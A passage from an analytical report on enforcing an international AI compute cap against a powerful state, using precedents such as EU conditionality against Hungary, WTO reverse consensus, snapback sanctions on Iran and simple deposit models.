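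Less powerful states do lose their votes under the same article. Iran lost its vote in January 2022 and recovered it within weeks, when South Korea paid about $18 million of Iran's arrears from Iranian funds frozen there. Paying cost Iran little, and nobody could dispute the sum required to restore its vote. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had refused on principle to pay, and most members thought the UN was worth more with the Soviet Union in it.

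The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, normally decides by consensus. In June 2022 it barred Russia from leadership roles and from decisions on standards, membership and the evaluation of other countries. On 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it suspended Russia's membership, the first time it had suspended a member. Russia still had to follow the FATF's standards and pay its contributions, and it remained a full member of the FATF's regional body for Eurasia. The FATF's deliberations are confidential, so it is unclear why Russia's partners did not block the suspension. They may have found it easy to accept because it did not affect Russia's banks. Ukraine also wanted the FATF to blacklist Russia, which would have hurt Russian trade, but members did not agree to do so in 2023 or 2024.

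The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended some of Syria's rights under a different kind of rule. Its members seek consensus on questions of substance, but if they still disagree after a 24-hour delay, they can decide by two-thirds of the votes cast. In April 2021, after the organisation's investigators had concluded that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons, 87 states voted for the suspension, 15 voted against and 34 abstained. Russia, China and Iran were among the opponents. Under consensus minus one, any one of them could have blocked the suspension, but here the opponents fell far short of the third of votes they needed. Syria lost its votes and its eligibility for office in the organisation, but still had to declare and destroy its weapons. It did not fully comply under Bashar al-Assad. Inspectors got much better access after his government fell in December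 2024, so the improvement again came from a change of government at home.

### Which states lose their rights

These are famous cases, and most concern wars or major violations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas compiled a dataset covering 198 countries and 534 organisations that each have a founding treaty, a secretariat and at least three members. They found 488 exits between 1914 and 2022, of which 387 were withdrawals and 101 were suspensions (including the few true expulsions). The first suspension was in 1939, and since then they have averaged little more than one a year across all these organisations. They became more common from the late 1990s, peaked in 2013 and then declined.

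Almost 70 per cent of the suspensions followed coups, serious election irregularities or large setbacks for democracy and human rights. An unconstitutional change of government is usually easy to see, and other governments share an interest in discouraging it. A secret training run is harder to prove, and some members may admire it. The data are therefore weak evidence of how often a body would suspend a member for breaking a technical limit.

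Good Authority reports that countries are less likely to be suspended if they are allied with a regional power, have more natural resources such as oil, or have larger economies. *Replication Data for: Credible Commitments?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas) summarises an earlier study by the same researchers, which used data from 1980 to 2010 to examine why organisations with democratic commitments suspended some violators but let many others keep their membership. Voting rules and the size of an organisation created veto points that made suspension less frequent, and other members shielded states with large oil reserves.

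For an AI body, computing power and chips could play the part that oil played in that study. A has 45 per cent of the computing power and supplies E with chips. On this evidence, a suspension clause would be most likely to work against D, whose breach would probably matter least. The clause could still be worth having if secret projects would be hidden in small members, but founders should not expect it to restrain A merely because it is in the treaty.

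Almost 80 per cent of suspended countries later return to the same organisation, compared with about half of those that withdraw. Suspension therefore seldom ends a relationship for good, but the return rate does not establish whether suspension changes a country's behaviour. Organisations sometimes readmit members that have not fully met the conditions, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that exits alone rarely bring about deep reforms. There is also no comparison group of similar violators that kept their rights.

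Some suspended members leave altogether. von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, give the example of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger. African regional organisations suspended the three countries after coups. The countries then withdrew from the West African bloc ECOWAS, partly to save face, and formed their own alliance.

### Suspending A

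In the five-member body, E can save A under consensus minus one by objecting alone. Copying Article 7's first step would not help, because four-fifths of the four other members is 3.2, so all four would have to agree. The same threshold allows five dissenters among 26 states.

The chemical weapons organisation's rule works better if A is also excluded from the fallback vote. B, C and D then have three of the four votes, or 75 per cent, which meets the two-thirds threshold even if E sides with A. If A also won over D, the vote would be two against two and the motion would fail.

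Suppose instead that B and C win E over by guaranteeing it a supply of chips, and the suspension passes. A can no longer block an inspection, a budget or a lower cap, although each of the other four still can. But A has as many chips as before, and nobody has stopped its training run. If it also withholds its share of the budget, each of the others will have to pay 82 per cent more to make up the difference.

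The earlier repeated game, in which A earns 3 a round by keeping the cap and 5 by breaking it, gives an idea of how much A must value its vote for suspension to deter it. Suppose A breaks the cap once, then returns to compliance, and is certain to lose its vote from the next round onwards. At δ = 0.9, a one-round suspension deters A only if the vote is worth at least 2.22 a round to it, about three-quarters of what it earns by keeping the cap, which is implausible for a vote. A five-round suspension deters A if the vote is worth at least 0.54 a round, and a permanent one if it is worth at least 0.22. If A keeps exceeding the cap while suspended, even permanent suspension deters it only if the vote is worth at least 2.22 a round.

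A's option to leave also limits how much it can lose from a permanent suspension. If A could earn 2.5 a round outside the body, it could lose at most 0.5 a round, because it would leave rather than accept less. If it could earn 2.8 outside, it could lose only 0.2, and no permanent suspension would deter it. How much A could earn outside depends on what the others do after it leaves, including whether they keep trading with it and whether they keep to the cap themselves.

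### Losing influence over the most important member

The main objection to suspension is that it pushes away the member whose restraint the body most needs. Yugoslavia's refusal to keep the observers and the Council of Europe's experience with Russia both fit this objection. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly suspended the Russian delegation's vote in 2014 over the annexation of Crimea. Russia stopped paying its contributions in 2017, and in 2019 the assembly restored the delegation's rights while Russia still held Crimea. The Council of Europe expelled Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and people mistreated by the Russian state later lost the right to take new abuses to the European Court of Human Rights. In an AI body, the equivalent loss would be the inspectors' access to A's data centres.

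A partial reply is that suspension and expulsion have different legal effects. A suspended A remains bound by the cap and must keep admitting inspectors, so the others can still call a refusal a breach. If they expel A, it can refuse inspectors without breaking any rule. This is a good reason to leave expulsion out of an AI treaty, or to reserve it for a member that has already stopped cooperating entirely. But a legal duty to admit inspectors doesn't guarantee them access to a data centre, and Yugoslavia was still formally bound by its CSCE commitments when the observers left.

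Defenders of suspension can also question how much influence the body had before the suspension. If A was using its vote to block inspections of its own sites, the other members lose little by suspending that vote, and they can then order the inspections. This argument is much weaker if A was breaking the cap but otherwise cooperating, for example by reporting its smaller runs and sharing safety research. The members would then have to weigh the breach against the information they might lose by punishing it.

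Threats to leave are also less reliable than they sound. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite some calculations that governments fail to carry out about 90 per cent of their threats to withdraw from international organisations. Leaving damages a country's reputation as a reliable partner and makes other governments and investors more cautious. Countries are also no more likely to withdraw from organisations with tough enforcement. B should therefore not give in merely because A threatens to leave.

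These averages may not hold for A. Most of the organisations in the data impose lighter obligations than a cap on the most valuable AI systems would, and a government close to a decisive lead might care little about its reputation. Two other findings lead to opposite predictions. States whose preferences have moved away from other members' are more likely to withdraw, and a member that has just lost a vote on its own suspension is probably in that position. But states whose power is declining are also more likely to withdraw, while rising ones have reason to wait until they can bargain from a stronger position. If A is pulling ahead, it might accept a year without a vote and then demand better terms.

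The body might also survive A's departure. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubt that withdrawals generally kill organisations, although they warn in later work that the departure of founding members raises the risk. An organisation for postal rates or fisheries can do useful work without one large member, but this body's survival would have limited value if its cap no longer covered A.

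Founders can reduce the danger by choosing carefully which rights to suspend. The best rights to suspend are A's vote, its eligibility for office and its say over inspectors, because losing them weakens its ability to obstruct. Removing A's seat at technical meetings or its emergency contacts with the other members would be a poor choice, since the others would lose information too. The FATF's handling of Russia offers a rough model: it imposed restrictions in stages, while Russia's duties continued throughout and Russia remained active in a regional body. An AI treaty could add that A recovers its vote automatically once inspectors confirm that it has met the stated conditions, so that E, or any other member with a grievance, cannot delay its return.

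## Making money and access conditional on compliance

Suspending A's vote does little if A cares more about its training run than about the vote. Most members care more about money, chips and computing time than about their votes, and a body can make these resources depend on compliance in three ways. It can withhold a benefit that it has not yet delivered, such as next year's research grant. It can keep a deposit that the member handed over on joining. Or it can charge a penalty that the member must pay after the breach.

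These methods differ mainly in who has the money when the dispute begins. A penalty is the hardest to collect, because A has the money and can refuse to pay. With a deposit, A has already handed the money over, but somebody still has to decide that A has lost it. Withholding a benefit takes the least effort, because the body doesn't have to act.

### The vote needed to pay

A body that requires unanimity can easily fail to act, because any member can block a decision. Suppose A receives a grant every quarter unless the members vote to stop it. Either A or E can block that vote, and the money keeps coming. But if every payment needs a unanimous vote, B can withhold the grant by objecting alone, even if E supports A. The voting rule for payments may therefore matter more than the one for punishments.

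The drawback is that B can also object when A has done nothing wrong. Suppose each of the other four members has a 5 per cent chance of blocking any given payment for unrelated reasons. An innocent A would receive about 81 per cent of its payments and have only a 44 per cent chance of receiving four in a row. The threat of withholding payments would also be weaker, because a member that expects to miss a fifth of its grants anyway has less to lose by cheating. D could also demand favours every quarter in return for its consent.

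The body could avoid most of this by paying A whenever its inspectors certify that A has kept the cap and let them into its data centres. No member could then hold up A's payments while A complied, and if A shut the inspectors out, it would lose the payment without anyone having to prove a breach.

### The European Union and Hungary

The European Union used both arrangements against Hungary. It would pay some money unless governments voted to stop it, and would pay the rest only after Hungary had carried out reforms. According to Kirst, a legal scholar, the idea of linking the EU budget to the rule of law arose in the European Commission in 2017, after officials recognised that Article 7 was not working.

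The European Union's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2020/2092* (2020), known as the conditionality regulation, lets the Council suspend or reduce payments to a member state on a proposal from the Commission. The Council decides by qualified majority, which requires 55 per cent of the states, or 15 of the 27, with 65 per cent of the population (Civic Space Watch, 2022). As many as 12 governments can therefore object without stopping the measure if the other 15 have enough people, while a single objection defeats the key finding under Article 7. The accused state keeps its vote, but Hungary and Poland together could not have blocked a decision. The Commission's 2018 proposal would have made the measures even easier to pass, because they would have taken effect unless a qualified majority rejected them within a month (European Sources Online, *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2020/2092*).

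The regulation is narrower than Article 7. A breach of the rule of law counts only if it affects the EU's budget or finances, or seriously risks doing so, "in a sufficiently direct way". The inability of courts to review public contracts would count, but pressure on newspapers usually would not. The measures must be proportionate, and the state must normally keep paying the farmers, firms and students the EU money was meant for.

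The procedure takes roughly five to nine months if everyone keeps to the time limits. The accused state has one to three months to answer the Commission's written findings and another month to comment on the planned measures. The Council then has one month to decide, or three in exceptional circumstances. A state that considers its treatment unfair can ask for the heads of government to discuss its case. This delays the decision, normally until no later than three months after the proposal, but does not give the state a veto.

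Hungary and Poland could not veto the regulation itself, so in late 2020 they threatened to block the EU's seven-year budget and pandemic recovery fund, which did need unanimity. The other governments kept the regulation but agreed that the Commission would not use it until the EU's Court of Justice had ruled on its legality. The regulation applied from January 2021, but the threat delayed its use by more than a year. On 16 February 2022 the court dismissed both countries' challenges, holding that the regulation protects the budget and does not punish breaches of the EU's values as such, so it does not bypass Article 7.

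In December 2022 the Council suspended €6.3 billion of Hungary's regional funding. Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria* attributes the suspension to weak anti-corruption rules, conflicts of interest and irregularities in public procurement. The Council also prohibited new EU grants to the public-interest trusts that ran many Hungarian universities, which excluded those universities from the Erasmus+ exchange programme and the Horizon Europe research fund.

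The Commission needed no such vote to withhold most of the money that Hungary went without. It only had to not accept that Hungary had qualified. To draw on the recovery fund, Hungary had to meet 27 "super-milestones" and more than 100 other targets. The general rules on regional funding also let the Commission refuse to reimburse a state that did not meet certain conditions, such as having independent courts.

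| Money | How the EU withheld it | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| €6.3 billion in regional funds | Vote of the Council in December 2022 | €4.2 billion released in October 2026, the rest lost |
| €10.2 billion in regional funds | Commission did not accept that the courts were independent | Hungary could claim it from December 2023 |
| About €10 billion from the recovery fund | Reforms not completed | Commission still assessing Hungary's claim in early October 2026 |
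| About €2 billion in regional funds | Concerns about asylum, child protection law and academic freedom | Still blocked in September 2026 |

Under the regulation, if the Council suspends funds budgeted for one year, the EU can restore them only until the end of the second year after that. Hungary permanently lost about €2.1 billion because of this time limit, and no further vote was needed.

### Vetoes as a way to get the money back

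Although Hungary could not veto the suspension, it could block other measures its partners wanted. In December 2022, after the Commission had proposed suspending €7.5 billion, Hungary was blocking an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies. Within a few days Hungary dropped both vetoes, and the other governments reduced the suspension to €6.3 billion and approved Hungary's plan for the recovery fund. They justified the lower sum by citing reforms Hungary had begun, but diplomats had negotiated all four matters together.

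A year later, on 13 December 2023, the Commission accepted that Hungary had made its courts independent enough and let it claim the €10.2 billion, or about $12.1 billion according to the Los Angeles Times' *European Union unlocks billions in funding for Hungary after rapid reforms* (2026). The next day Viktor Orbán left the room while the other 26 leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine, a decision he had promised to block. That night he vetoed €50 billion in aid to Ukraine, then said on the radio that this was an opportunity for Hungary to get all of its money. He dropped the veto on 1 February 2024 without getting any more of the money released.

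The Commission denied any link between the €10.2 billion and Ukraine. Hungary had passed a judicial reform that spring, so the Commission had a legal reason to pay. But the European Parliament considered the reform inadequate, and in March 2024 it sued the Commission over the decision. We can't tell from the timing alone whether Hungary's threat led to the release, but the Commission had a strong motive to be generous because it could decide by itself and a summit was due the next day.

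An AI body would be more exposed to such bargaining if A had a veto over everything. Suppose B, C and D withhold A's computing time by majority vote, but lowering the cap still requires unanimity. A can offer to consent to a lower cap in return for its computing time, even if it has not stopped the forbidden training run. The founders could let the inspectors alone decide whether A has met the conditions, so that B, C and D would have nothing to trade. They could also require unanimity for only a few decisions.

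### Whether the money changed Hungary's conduct

Under Orbán, the money seems to have led to some specific reforms. His government set up an anti-corruption authority in 2022 and gave a council of judges more power in 2023, both in response to EU conditions. But it did not change the university trusts enough to satisfy the Commission, and it let €2.1 billion lapse. One explanation is that the people who decide whether to reform don't always bear the loss of the money. Orbán's circle benefited from its control over contracts and institutions, while the missing funds hurt the whole country.

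The large changes followed the election of April 2026. Péter Magyar had campaigned on recovering the money, so the freeze may have helped him win. However, Hungary's economy had stagnated for years partly for other reasons, and voters who disliked corruption would have had cause to vote for him anyway. Once Magyar was in office, conditionality clearly affected the timing of the reforms. The Irish Times' *EU agrees plan to unblock €16bn in frozen funds to Hungary* (2026) reports that Hungary would lose the €10 billion from the recovery fund unless it completed a list of reforms by 31 August. Pala's *EU unlocks billions in funds for Hungary after reform progress* (2026) lists several of the changes, including a decision to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, new procurement rules and the gradual abolition of the trusts. At the end of August, Hungary announced that it had met all the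 conditions.

The deadline also put pressure on the Commission. The Irish Times reports that EU officials had wanted Hungary's pension system overhauled but postponed this because there was too little time. Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026) reports that the Council ended the 2022 measures in October and restored access to Erasmus+ and Horizon Europe. In *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden*, Freund (2026) writes that he and two other members of the European Parliament visited Budapest and found that the reforms largely met the conditions, but that it was not yet clear how they would work in practice.

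In this case, making funds conditional on compliance brought small changes from an unwilling government and quick changes from a willing one. It worked better than Article 7, which imposed no measurable loss on Hungary, but for more than three years it did not end the practices that had led to the suspension of funds.

### Russia and the ozone treaty

Conditional funding has worked better with members that want to comply but cannot afford to. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required industrialised countries to stop producing and using the main ones by 1 January 1996. In May 1995 Russia gave notice that it would miss the date. Its output of the chemicals had been falling, but only because its economy had collapsed. Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, reports that Russia wanted up to five more years, financial help and no new limits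 on its exports.

A committee of ten parties examined the case, but it could only make recommendations. Russia was a member (Ozone Secretariat, *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure*, 1995). The committee and Russia could not agree on monitoring and trade, so the committee sent its proposals to the meeting of all parties without Russia's full support. The parties usually seek consensus, but their rules let them decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. In December 1995 they adopted the proposals almost unchanged, over Russia's objections.

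The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18* allowed Russia to export the chemicals to other former Soviet states in the Commonwealth of Independent States, provided it prevented their resale elsewhere. The decision also recommended international aid. In return, Russia was to report every year on its phase-out plan. If questions arose about its reports or actions, it would receive payments only if it settled them with the committee.

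The aid came mainly from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects. Werksman explains that the fund would not pay a country in Russia's position until the committee and the treaty's secretariat had endorsed the project. Russia led a group of countries on the fund's council, but that influence could not get it the money without the endorsement.

The World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004) puts the GEF grant, approved in May 1996, at $60 million. Russia had used about $52.4 million of it when the project closed in 2004. The fund approved the work in three stages, so it could adjust later spending to earlier results. Part of the grant went into a separate programme that paid Russian factories to stop making the chemicals. Individual donor countries provided most of that programme's roughly $27 million. The World Bank rated the project's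 outcome satisfactory but the Russian government's performance unsatisfactory.

Some of the improvement would have happened without the grant. According to a later decision published by the Ozone Secretariat, Russia's use of chlorofluorocarbons, the best-known of these chemicals, fell by 41 per cent between 1995 and 1996. The grant took effect only at the end of September 1996, so it can explain little of that fall. The payments to factories probably mattered more. Production of the controlled chemicals, weighted by the harm they do to the ozone layer, doubled from about 14,200 tonnes in 1998 to 29,000 in 2000, the last year before the factories stopped. The World Bank said producers would have kept supplying the market if they had no financial reason to close. The rise also illustrates a risk of paying for closure, since producers who expect compensation have no reason to close early.

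Russia took about the five extra years it had asked for, though with reports, export limits and outside supervision. It had good reasons to cooperate, because it depended on the goodwill of richer countries and could have lost export markets by leaving the treaty. The aid paid for the work of complying, such as converting factories that made refrigerators and aerosols. A similar arrangement could help D if it cannot afford monitoring equipment for its data centres. It would do little about A, which breaks the cap because it wants a larger model.

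### What an AI body could withhold

An AI body could make several benefits conditional, but each has a weakness.

| Benefit | How the body could withhold it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared computing power | End the member's time on joint machines | Large members have their own |
| Chips | Refuse to approve new deliveries | The member keeps the chips it has |
| Access to AI models | Block its use of other members' models | A leading developer may not need them |
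| Safety research funds | Hold back the next grant | The member may do less safety research |
| Revenue from a joint model | Keep the member's share | There may be no revenue for years |

Chips are the most promising benefit to make conditional on compliance, because few countries can make them. In Scher and colleagues' draft agreement of November 2025, access to chips is a reward for joining. Only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. The agreement's technical body normally approves chip sales to parties and refuses sales to everyone else. Countries outside the agreement could still rent monitored chips in a party's data centres over the internet, but Scher and colleagues suggest that the parties could cut off both this and access to their AI models.

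These rules reward membership more clearly than compliance. A party that breaks the training limit is still a party, so the presumption in favour of selling it chips still applies. The technical body could refuse a sale, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so either country could try to overturn a refusal that affected it.

The draft has a stronger rule for the machines that make chips. The executive council must approve every transfer of this equipment, even between parties, by consensus, and must consider whether the recipient might divert it or leave the agreement. If China were in breach, the United States could block China's imports of the equipment by withholding consent, and China could do the same to the United States. Disagreement would therefore hurt the country that wants to buy, but mostly in the long run, since it could keep training AI with the chips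 it has. The rule's effect also depends on suppliers that neither government controls. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which Scher and colleagues describe as critical for producing advanced chips.

The body has much less financial influence over its two leading members, the United States and China. Executive council members fund the regular budget and decide by consensus how to divide the cost, so each of the two countries can veto its own share. Neither depends on the body for income.

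A is in a similar position in the five-member body. Suppose the yearly budget is 100 units, of which A pays 45 and gets back 10 in research grants. If the others cut off the grants, A loses 10. If it then stops paying, it saves 45 and ends up 35 units better off than before the punishment. Cutting A's funding therefore puts no financial pressure on it, and A's retaliation could leave the body without inspectors. But if D pays 5 and receives computing time worth 20, losing that time leaves D 15 worse off even if it stops paying. Conditional funding is thus strongest against the members whose breaches probably matter least. Werksman notes that even while Russia was asking for aid in 1996, it owed more than $54 million to the ozone treaty's fund for developing countries. The parties had taken no formal decision on the debt.

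### How large a deposit would have to be

A deposit avoids A's retaliation because A pays it in advance. Suppose a breach is worth 10 units to A, and the body finds A in breach with probability q. If A then loses a deposit of size D and suffers no other penalty, its expected loss is qD, so the deposit deters A if

D ≥ 10/q.

When the chance of a finding is 50 per cent, the deposit has to be at least 20 units. If A's allies can veto the finding, the chance may fall to 10 per cent, which would raise the minimum deposit to 100 units. If A itself can veto the finding and always does, no deposit is large enough.

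The body may also wrongly find a compliant member in breach. If that happens with probability f, A can expect to lose fD even when it complies, so the deposit has to be at least 10/(q − f).

| Chance of a finding if A is guilty | Chance of a finding if A is innocent | Deposit needed | Expected loss of an honest A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 20 | 0 |
| 50% | 5% | 22.2 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 0% | 100 | 0 |
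| 10% | 5% | 200 | 10 |

More money therefore cannot simply offset a veto over findings. In the last row, an honest A expects to lose as much from wrongful findings as it would gain from a breach. It would join only if membership were worth more to it than that expected loss.

A delay in reaching a finding raises the required deposit further. If a finding takes four years and A's discount factor is 0.9 a year, the deposit has to rise from 20 units to about 30, assuming that A would otherwise get it back with interest. Each member's deposit should also depend on what a breach is worth to that member. If a breach were worth only 1 unit to D and the chance of a finding were 50 per cent, a deposit of 2 units would be enough. D might not be able to afford A's 20.

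This assumes that A can put a price on the breach. A government that expects the next training run to give it a decisive lead over its rivals may value that run at more than any deposit it would agree to pay. Deposits are better suited to deterring ordinary commercial breaches, such as training a somewhat larger model to win customers.

A deposit also deters only while some of it is left. Once A has lost all 20 units, it might as well continue the forbidden run. The founders could instead ask for 60 units, take 20 for each breach, and require A to refill the deposit before it regained its other rights.

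### Who holds the deposit and who releases it

If A keeps the deposit in its own treasury, it has only promised to pay a penalty. If B holds it, A has to trust a rival, and B could seize the money in an unrelated quarrel. An account run jointly by all the members is safer but brings back the veto, because A can refuse to sign the transfer. A bank or international institution in a country outside the dispute would be better, if its instructions leave it no choice and the country's courts and government will let it follow them.

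The instructions have to specify what happens when the members disagree. If the holder returns the money unless the members find a breach, A can recover its deposit by blocking the finding. If the holder keeps the money unless all the other members clear A, B can take an innocent A's deposit by refusing to clear it. With the 5 per cent chance of an unrelated objection used above, an honest A would lose its deposit almost one time in five.

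A panel of experts, rather than either side, could decide whether A gets its deposit back. The holder would return the deposit on a fixed date unless the panel had reported a breach or certified that A had refused an inspection. A would still need a right of appeal, but the holder would keep the money until the appeal was decided. Delay would then hurt A more than the others, whereas they are hurt more when A can delay a penalty.

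The founders must also decide who receives a forfeited deposit. Paying it to the other members would give them a reason to insist on the punishment, as the penance described earlier does, but also a reason to accuse A falsely. False accusations are less dangerous if the experts who rule on them get none of the money. If the deposit were spent on inspections instead, the other members would not gain directly, although A's rivals would still benefit from A's loss.

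A could deposit chips instead of money by placing some in a data centre in C's territory. It could use them remotely while it complied, but would lose them after a breach, and with them computing power as well as wealth. But Scher and colleagues put the working life of AI chips at only a few years, so A would have to keep replacing them. Otherwise, a deposit that deterred it in the first year might be worth very little by the fifth.

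## Measures that take effect without a new vote

A bank that holds a deposit can follow written instructions without consulting the members. Founders can apply the same idea to other measures by agreeing at the outset that a defined event will have a defined consequence, without a further vote. A member that breaks an agreed cap cannot veto the consequence, because it consented to it in advance.

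| Design | How it might work against A | What A can still block |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | A training run that reaches the cap stops by itself | Changes to the trigger |
| Reverse consensus | B requests an inspection, which goes ahead unless all members agree to stop it | Nothing, as long as B persists |
| Expiring permission | A's permission to run a data centre ends after three months | Nothing, since A needs the renewal |
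| Delegated emergency power | The body's director lowers the cap for 30 days | Making the lower cap permanent |

An automatic trigger takes effect without any member having to make an accusation, which is useful when members are afraid of A. Reverse consensus requires at least one member willing to act, and an emergency power depends on one official's judgement.

### Trade rulings that stand unless everyone objects

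The 166 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) normally decide by consensus, but since 1995 they have used reverse consensus in trade disputes, which means a ruling is adopted unless there is a consensus to reject it. Under the older trade treaty, the GATT, a government could block a ruling against itself. *Arrested Norm Development* recounts that in 1988 the European Economic Community admitted this might seem "illogical".

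A government that believes another has broken WTO rules must first hold talks with it. If the talks have not settled the dispute after 60 days, it can request a panel of independent experts, usually three. A body of all WTO members sets up the panels, adopts their reports and monitors how governments respond. The accused government can block the first request. At the next meeting, the body sets up the panel unless every member, including the complainant, agrees not to.

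The panel's report passes in much the same way. Members have at least 20 days to study it, and within 60 days they adopt it unless they all agree to reject it or one of the parties appeals. If the loser does not comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, for instance by raising tariffs, and members can again refuse only by consensus. Members have never rejected a report this way, since the winner would have to agree to reject a ruling in its own favor.

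Brazil is using the procedure now. On 24 November 2026 the United States blocked its first request for a panel on extra American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent, according to iG's *EUA barram pedido do Brasil contra tarifaço na OMC* (2026). Brazil can repeat the request on 17 December, and the United States cannot stop the panel then unless Brazil agrees to drop it. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) explains that the duties follow two investigations under Section 301 of the US Trade Act. Exame's *EUA bloqueiam na OMC pedido do Brasil contra tarifas de até 37,5%* (2026) reports that they affect 23.1 per cent of Brazil's sales to the United States. Brazil opened the case in late July, so it will have waited more than four months for a panel, and the duties stay in force while it waits.

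Governments that defend the system also use the first refusal. The EU objected to a Russian request for a panel in July, according to its *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026).

### The empty appeal bench

The WTO's founders removed the veto over rulings but kept one over the appointment of judges. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, whose seven seats WTO members fill by consensus. The United States has refused to fill vacancies, and since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear an appeal. It has had none since November 2020, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA bloqueiam pedido do Brasil para instalar painel na OMC*. The hundredth American refusal came on 25 September 2026, according to McLoone (2026), *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

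The losing side therefore has its veto back, because it can stop a report's adoption by filing an appeal that no judge will hear. In The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), the organisation's head, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, says that such a judgment "goes into the void". Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year. Kanth's *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026) describes one that the United States itself filed in February 2026, against a panel ruling on American tax credits.

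Washington has reasons to object besides winning cases. It accuses the judges of exceeding their mandate, and in a 2020 report USTR, the American trade office, complained that they repeatedly missed the 90-day deadline for appeals. Some other governments shared part of this criticism. But 130 members have asked to fill the seats, and one objection is enough to block the appointments. *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks* (Kanth, 2026) reports that new talks on reform began in June 2026. In late October Okonjo-Iweala said reform was moving more slowly than the WTO would like.

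The rest of the WTO's dispute system still works to some extent. According to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, members brought 22 new cases in two years and adopted the panel reports in five disputes without an appeal. Sixty-one members have joined an interim arrangement to arbitrate appeals among themselves, but the United States has not. Members have even authorised the EU to impose countermeasures against the United States in a case about olives, according to *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*. The United States also still accepts negative consensus in principle. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*, it supports a plan to consider a delayed report "under the negative consensus decision rule", unless either party appeals first.

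In practice, automatic adoption now binds a losing government only if that government chooses not to appeal or has joined the interim arrangement. An AI treaty could avoid this problem with two clauses. One would keep judges and inspectors in office until their successors arrived. The other would put a ruling into effect if the appeal had not been decided within 90 days, which would give the losing member a reason to help appoint appeal judges.

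### The return of sanctions on Iran

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the UN Security Council lifted sanctions. Western negotiators expected Russia or China to veto any later attempt to restore them, so the Council's resolution 2231 allowed sanctions to return without a vote to restore them, through a mechanism diplomats call "snapback". A participant in the deal could start the process by notifying the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". If the Council did not adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted within 30 days, six earlier resolutions applied again. Any permanent member could veto the resolution to keep sanctions lifted, so a single Western government could bring them back.

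The United States first tried to use the mechanism to restore UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members objected that it no longer had the right to do so because it had left the nuclear deal in 2018. The United States declared the sanctions back in force, but most other governments continued to treat them as lifted.

Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it was due to expire. By then Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and the deal allowed enrichment only to 3.67 per cent. The three governments offered a delay of up to six months if Iran restored access for inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. A Russian and Chinese proposal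 for a six-month delay failed by the same vote a week later, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

Russia and China could not veto the sanctions, but they disputed the trigger's validity, arguing that the Europeans had skipped the deal's dispute procedure. Together with Iran, they declared that resolution 2231 had expired in October with all its restrictions. A government that considers sanctions void is unlikely to enforce them, so the obstruction shifted from voting to enforcement. The European Union did not need Russian or Chinese consent to restore its own sanctions, and it did so within days.

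The mechanism worked as its drafters intended, but it does not seem to have deterred Iran, which began to exceed the limits in 2019. One reason may be that the United States had already restored its own sanctions, which left Iran with much less to lose.

### Inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The Executive Council of the convention's organisation can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours, 31 of its 41 members (three-quarters) find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both sit on the council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them don't object.

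Scher and colleagues took challenge inspections from this convention but reversed the voting rule, so their council must approve each inspection by consensus. A small AI body could not copy the original rule word for word. With five members, stopping an inspection by a three-quarters vote would take four votes. If B accused A, only C, D and E could vote, so nobody could stop even an absurd request. Requiring three-quarters of the eligible members instead would fix this, and C, D and E would then all have to object to stop an inspection.

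No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years, although several accused others of violations. An accuser may have to reveal how it got its information, and it looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. When Britain accused Russia over the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, it asked the organisation's experts to examine samples in Britain and did not demand an inspection in Russia. The accused government also has time to remove evidence, because it need not let the inspectors into the site until 108 hours after they reach the country. In that time, the 10,000 AI chips described earlier could complete almost two training runs at the drafts' limit.

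Perhaps the threat of inspection has deterred some violations, but an unused power leaves no evidence of that.

### Thirty days for the director-general

The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues gives an emergency power to the director-general, the head of the agreement's technical body. If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general can immediately change the training limits, the boundaries of forbidden research, or the number of chips above which a cluster is monitored. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it, and the United States and China can each veto that approval.

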